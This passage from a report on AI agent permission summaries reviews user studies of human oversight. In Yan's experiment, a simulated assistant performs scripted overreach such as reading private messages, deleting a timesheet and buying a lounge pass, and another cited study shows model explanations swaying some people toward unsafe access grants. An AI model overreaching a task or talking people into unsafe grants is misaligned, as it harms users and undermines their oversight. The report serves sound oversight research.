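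The summary can also tell the employee which actions will never produce a prompt. Choosing "don't ask again" changes the policy, so the summary should update immediately and show how to reverse the choice.

With automated review, the summary may be the only place where most people learn what the agent can do, and it can no longer accurately include "asks you first." If the office assistant used such a reviewer for mail, its summary could read: "An automated check decides whether the assistant may send or delete mail. It can make mistakes, and you won't see messages before they go."

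One developer surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted to "decide exactly what the agent can access, modify, delete, or deploy" without having to supervise every action. A summary could help someone make those decisions, but it can't ensure that they set good limits. In Yan's experiment, rules set in advance stopped less overreach than approving each action did.

People also need a reason to look at the summary again after the first day, so any change that makes it wrong could trigger a short notice. The notice should show only what has changed, such as "The assistant can now delete calendar events without asking", and link to the full summary. If the full summary appeared every morning, people would probably learn to dismiss it as quickly as they dismiss prompts.

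## Testing whether summaries lead to better decisions

A permission summary may not change what people approve, even if they see it at the right moment. To test this, researchers have to watch people make decisions, and nobody appears to have done so yet with a summary of a real agent's policy. The closest experiment is Yan's, which compared what people approved under three permission systems.

### Three ways to supervise the same agent

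Yan ran the experiment in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. The simulated assistant sorted their inbox and calendar in the morning, handled their trip to the airport in the afternoon, and finished their travel plans in the evening. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for these tasks, and the other seven were overreach.

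The 34 people in the first group approved or refused each action themselves. The 44 people in the second group had an automated reviewer, a language model that let some actions run and passed the rest to them. The 35 people in the third group set rules before the day began, choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of the four consequences (spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information).

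| | Approving each action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than the first group (plausible range: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 15 points less than the second group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

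The reviewer could only allow an action or pass it to a person, so every refusal in the second group came from a person. The 53.9% therefore isn't comparable with the block rate of a reviewer that can stop actions itself, like the one in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands.

### Rules that left the decision for later

The third group's rules stopped so little because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10.

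The 35 participants faced a total of 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, and "Do it automatically" rules let 15 run. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group.

The assistant didn't need any private information that day. A "Never" rule would have stopped it from reading bank transactions and private messages without interfering with the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose one. Everyone set their rules before seeing any of the actions, though, and it's reasonable to keep an option open when you don't know what you'll need.

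When a prompt did appear, the third group was also the most likely to approve it.

| Overreach action | Approving each action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
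| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this difference comes from who saw the prompts. People firmly against letting the assistant read their messages could choose "Never", so those who answered the prompt were more willing to allow it. But this can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of overreach actions in the third group ran, with or without a prompt, compared with 40% in the first.

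Yan's data can't explain the rest. Setting rules may have reassured people. In Brandimarte and colleagues' experiments, control over publication similarly seems to have made students more willing to reveal sensitive information.

Some participants also approved things they had earlier ruled out. Before the day began, everyone answered eight questions about similar situations, such as whether the assistant should read their private messages without being asked. In the third group, 56 prompts involved a kind of overreach that the participant had said should never happen. Participants approved 24 of these prompts.

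### Plain descriptions in every group

All three groups saw the same plain-language descriptions, so the experiment can't show whether plain wording helps. To test that, Yan would have needed another group that saw only technical tool names or raw commands.

Many people approved overreach even when a prompt described it plainly. People who decided on every action weren't just approving everything, since they approved 94% of the actions the task needed and 40% of those it didn't.

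The instructions may have encouraged some of the approvals. They said the assistant would help "wrap up your trip plans", which could easily include travel insurance. The consent screen also said there were no right or wrong answers. Deleting an old work timesheet fitted the task less clearly, but 12 of the 34 people in the first group approved that too. The timesheet wasn't real, and they might have been more careful with their own files.

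Another weakness is that not everyone was assigned to a group at random. The software assigned people at random at first, but only 16 of the 94 usable participants were in the third group, so Yan recruited 19 more for that group alone. The extra participants didn't create the result, because the third group had already blocked 25 points less overreach than the first in the original random sample.

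16 out of 94 is a surprisingly small share if people were equally likely to be assigned to each group. More people may have given up when they had to set rules first, which would have left a more patient or more interested group.

Yan registered the main comparisons in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards, but the analysis of why the rules stopped so little was exploratory. The study is a recent preprint by a single author, so other researchers need to repeat it before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

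After the simulated day, participants rated their effort, uncertainty, control and understanding, and their willingness to use such a system. None of these ratings differed reliably between the third group and either of the others, so a company that tested the three designs with a satisfaction survey could easily have concluded that they worked equally well.

### What the task needs

A permission summary covers what an agent can do on any task, but whether an action is overreach depends on the task the person has given the agent. Better wording can't solve this problem in the experiment.

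Suppose an employee tells the office assistant, "Find the latest invoice from the printing company and save it in Projects."

| Action | Under the policy | Needed for the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Search mail for the invoice | Runs without asking | Yes |
| Search mail for messages from the employee's doctor | Runs without asking | No |
| Save the invoice in Projects with the writing tool | Needs approval | Yes |
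| Delete the original email | Needs approval | No |

An accurate summary gives the employee all the information in the middle column but none from the last, so someone who understood it perfectly could still approve the deletion. The policy also treats the two searches the same way, so the employee wouldn't get a prompt about the doctor's messages. Only the employee's request shows that the assistant had no reason to look for them.

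Software can compare an action with the user's request, and the automated reviewer in Yan's experiment did this well. Given the task and a neutral description of each action, it allowed eight actions, all of them necessary, and referred ten to participants, including all seven that were overreach. Participants knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted their request, but they still approved overreach 46% of the time.

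Eighteen scripted actions are an easy test for a reviewer, since real requests are often vaguer. But the result suggests that "the assistant is unsure" may be too weak a warning, even when software correctly flags the questionable actions. The prompt could instead state the specific mismatch: "You asked it to save an invoice. Deleting the email isn't part of that."

### Sharing data that people know is unnecessary

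*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* offers some evidence on whether people act on this kind of knowledge. The 203 participants decided what data an agent could share and also picked the data they thought it needed for a request, so the researchers could compare their decisions with their beliefs.

| Data | What the participant thought | How often they shared it |
|---|---|---|
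| Needed | Needed | 89% |
| Needed | Not needed | 67% |
| Not needed | Needed | 78% |
| Not needed | Not needed | 38% |

People shared unneeded data about half as often when they recognised that the agent didn't need it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain an agent's access better, though people who recognised unneeded data may have been more careful in general. People still shared the data in more than a third of the cases where they knew it was unnecessary.

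The study began with questions about privacy to make participants more cautious, and every sharing decision came with a warning that the agent or its tools might collect data they didn't need. Even so, 97% of participants shared something unnecessary at least once.

Participants also often made the opposite mistake and shared too little. They withheld Social Security numbers in 46% of cases, though tasks such as filing taxes may require one. A summary that only made people more suspicious would probably make this mistake more common.

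A language model generated the requests, and data counted as "needed" if the researchers had listed it as necessary for the tool. A participant might have had a sensible reason to disagree. When an agent asked for a workspace name, people shared it unnecessarily 89% of the time, but it's hard to see much harm in that.

What people were willing to share also depended heavily on context. They chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment data but only 22% of financial data. Even within travel, they chose it for 44% of calendar data and 18% of cloud storage data, where the files included passport scans. "Can read your files" therefore gives someone too little information to decide sensibly. "Can read your files, including passport scans" would be more useful, if the writer knows the scans are there.

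The researchers also built a model to predict people's decisions, so that an agent wouldn't have to keep asking. It matched people's own "always" and "never" choices 85.1% of the time, but a program that always shared would have matched 69% of them. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the model's accuracy was only 66.9%.

A model can match a person's choice and still make a bad one. If people habitually share too much, a model that accurately predicts their choices will also share too much.

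### When explanations change people's minds

Explaining a decision can influence people more than describing the access alone. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 people to write a short statement of their privacy preferences and then decide whether to grant phone apps access to things like the camera or contacts. A language model made the same decisions using each person's statement. Participants then saw some of the model's decisions, with its reasons, and said whether they agreed.

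The participant's initial decision about whether to allow access differed from the model's in 611 of these cases. After reading the reasons, participants switched to the model's decision in 49% of those 611.

| Participant's first decision | Model's decision | Cases | Participant then agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Deny | 326 | 60% |
| Allow once | Deny | 65 | 65% |
| Deny | Allow | 220 | 27% |

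Most of the changes were towards caution. Some of these were probably improvements, because people had allowed 45% of the requests that the researchers thought they should refuse. In one of those requests, Instagram asked for camera access after the user had only liked a post.

But in about 60 cases, someone who had refused access changed their mind and granted it. Help Net Security's *AI vs. you*, a news report on the study, says that some users supported an unsafe decision after reading the explanation. Groschupp and colleagues don't count how often that happened. Some of the 60 changes may have been sensible, for example if someone had refused an app the microphone and then realised they couldn't make a call without it.

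The experiment can't show whether the model's explanations gave people good reasons or just persuasive ones. It also had no group that took a second look without an explanation, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. Participants had nothing at stake, and they were judging well-known apps that people may be inclined to trust.

Following people's stated preferences didn't reliably make the models safer either. Groschupp and colleagues compared models that had read a participant's statement with models that hadn't. Mistral Medium 3 allowed 24% of the requests it should have refused when it had the statements, up from 15% without them. GPT-4o's share fell slightly, from 17% to 13%. Some participants wrote that they were happy to grant almost anything but then refused many requests, while others did the reverse.

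This matters for summaries that include advice. "The assistant can read your bank transactions" leaves the decision to the reader. "The assistant reads your bank transactions to keep you within budget" also gives them a reason to agree, and the reason may be poor. Researchers testing a summary with explanations should include some bad explanations, and count changes towards safe and unsafe decisions separately. Otherwise, explanations that persuade people whether or not the decision is safe could look like a success.

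### Reviewing faster without reviewing better

After an agent finishes, people also decide whether to accept its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how well people find an agent's errors from its trace, the record of its steps and reasons. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent works in a web browser.

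In the first study, people used the existing trace, which listed every action and included summaries and screenshots. Many found it long and repetitive, and they missed errors. When they asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. When one participant ordered a pizza with side dishes, the agent's log listed three items in the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

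The researchers then tried three shorter presentations. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. When they missed an error, they often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. The flowchart drew attention to the agent's plan, but an agent can make mistakes in carrying out a sensible plan.

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. They report the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

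| Measure | Effect of the new interface (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 (faster) |
| Accuracy of the final judgement | 0.18 (no meaningful effect) |
| Confidence that the agent was right, when the participant had missed an error | 0.85 (more confident) |

The time saved is useful, but the rise in confidence is worrying, because people who missed an error with the new interface were more confident that there wasn't one, and so presumably less likely to check again. With only 12 participants, the estimates are rough, and a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone undetected.

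The participants were looking for wrong answers, not actions beyond the task. A permission summary could still have the same effect, because a short, orderly text may make people feel they have checked everything. For instance, an employee who has read a neat summary of the office assistant's access might approve its next request more quickly, without noticing that the request is unrelated to the task.

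Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that people's idea of a correct result often changed as the agent worked. Someone might ask for a cheap hotel, see the options, and decide that a quiet one matters more. An action that would have exceeded the request at the start of a task may later be what the person wants, so researchers have to record what participants are asking for at each decision.

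### Measuring better decisions

A trial for the office assistant could use the same three groups as the comprehension test, with one reading the policy file, one reading the summary, and one reading no text. The assistant's permissions, tasks and prompts would have to be the same for everyone, so that any difference between groups came from the text. Participants would first have a chance to change the permissions, and would then supervise the assistant while it worked.

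#### Overreach and necessary actions

Yan's two main measures are a good starting point:

- Overreach blocked = overreach actions that didn't run ÷ all overreach actions
- Required actions completed = required actions that ran ÷ all required actions

Both scores are needed because someone who refuses everything gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who approves everything does the opposite. Yan kept the two scores separate, which makes it easier to see whether a design improves people's judgement or only makes them stricter. "Never" rules in the experiment also blocked 11 necessary actions.

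The same measures can test changes to permissions. Suppose a participant reads that scripts may be able to open payroll files and turns scripts off. The researchers can then run the planned actions with the new settings. If the assistant can no longer read salaries but also can't produce a report the employee needs, the first score rises and the second falls.

As with the critical question in the comprehension test, the researchers should choose the most harmful actions in advance and report them separately, because an average gives a $12 insurance policy the same weight as a permanently deleted file.

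Both measures are based on the task, not on what the participant wanted. At the day's end, Yan showed participants the actions that had run and asked whether each was "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". A similar question in the trial would help distinguish actions that went beyond the task but were welcome from approvals that the participant regrets.

#### Time

The time should include reading the summary, changing settings and answering prompts. For example, in Yan's data, people with rules in place spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved every action. But setting the rules took about 31 seconds, so the total difference was only about 13 seconds, which could easily be due to chance.

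A trial lasting one short day is a harsh test of anything people set up once and use for months. A trial lasting several weeks would measure the benefits and drawbacks more fairly, including the time people spend rereading the summary when the permissions change.

#### Confidence and accuracy

After each decision, participants could rate their confidence that it was correct, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). If someone's average confidence is 90% but only 60% of their decisions are correct, they are overconfident by 30 percentage points.

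Suppose that people who read the policy file make the right decision 60% of the time and are 65% confident, while people who read the summary make the right decision 62% of the time and are 85% confident. The summary barely improves decisions and raises overconfidence from 5 points to 23, but it would probably look like a great improvement on a satisfaction survey.

#### The size of the trial

Yan's estimates, from groups of around 35 people, were uncertain by about 12 points in either direction. If decisions varied as much in a new trial, it would need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in how much overreach people blocked. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 400 per group.

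Participants should also take the comprehension test, but only after making their decisions, because the questions might alert them to the risks under study. If participants let a script run without knowing that it can read salaries, the summary still needs work. If they knew and let it run anyway, clearer wording is unlikely to help, and the employer may need a firmer limit, such as a sandbox.
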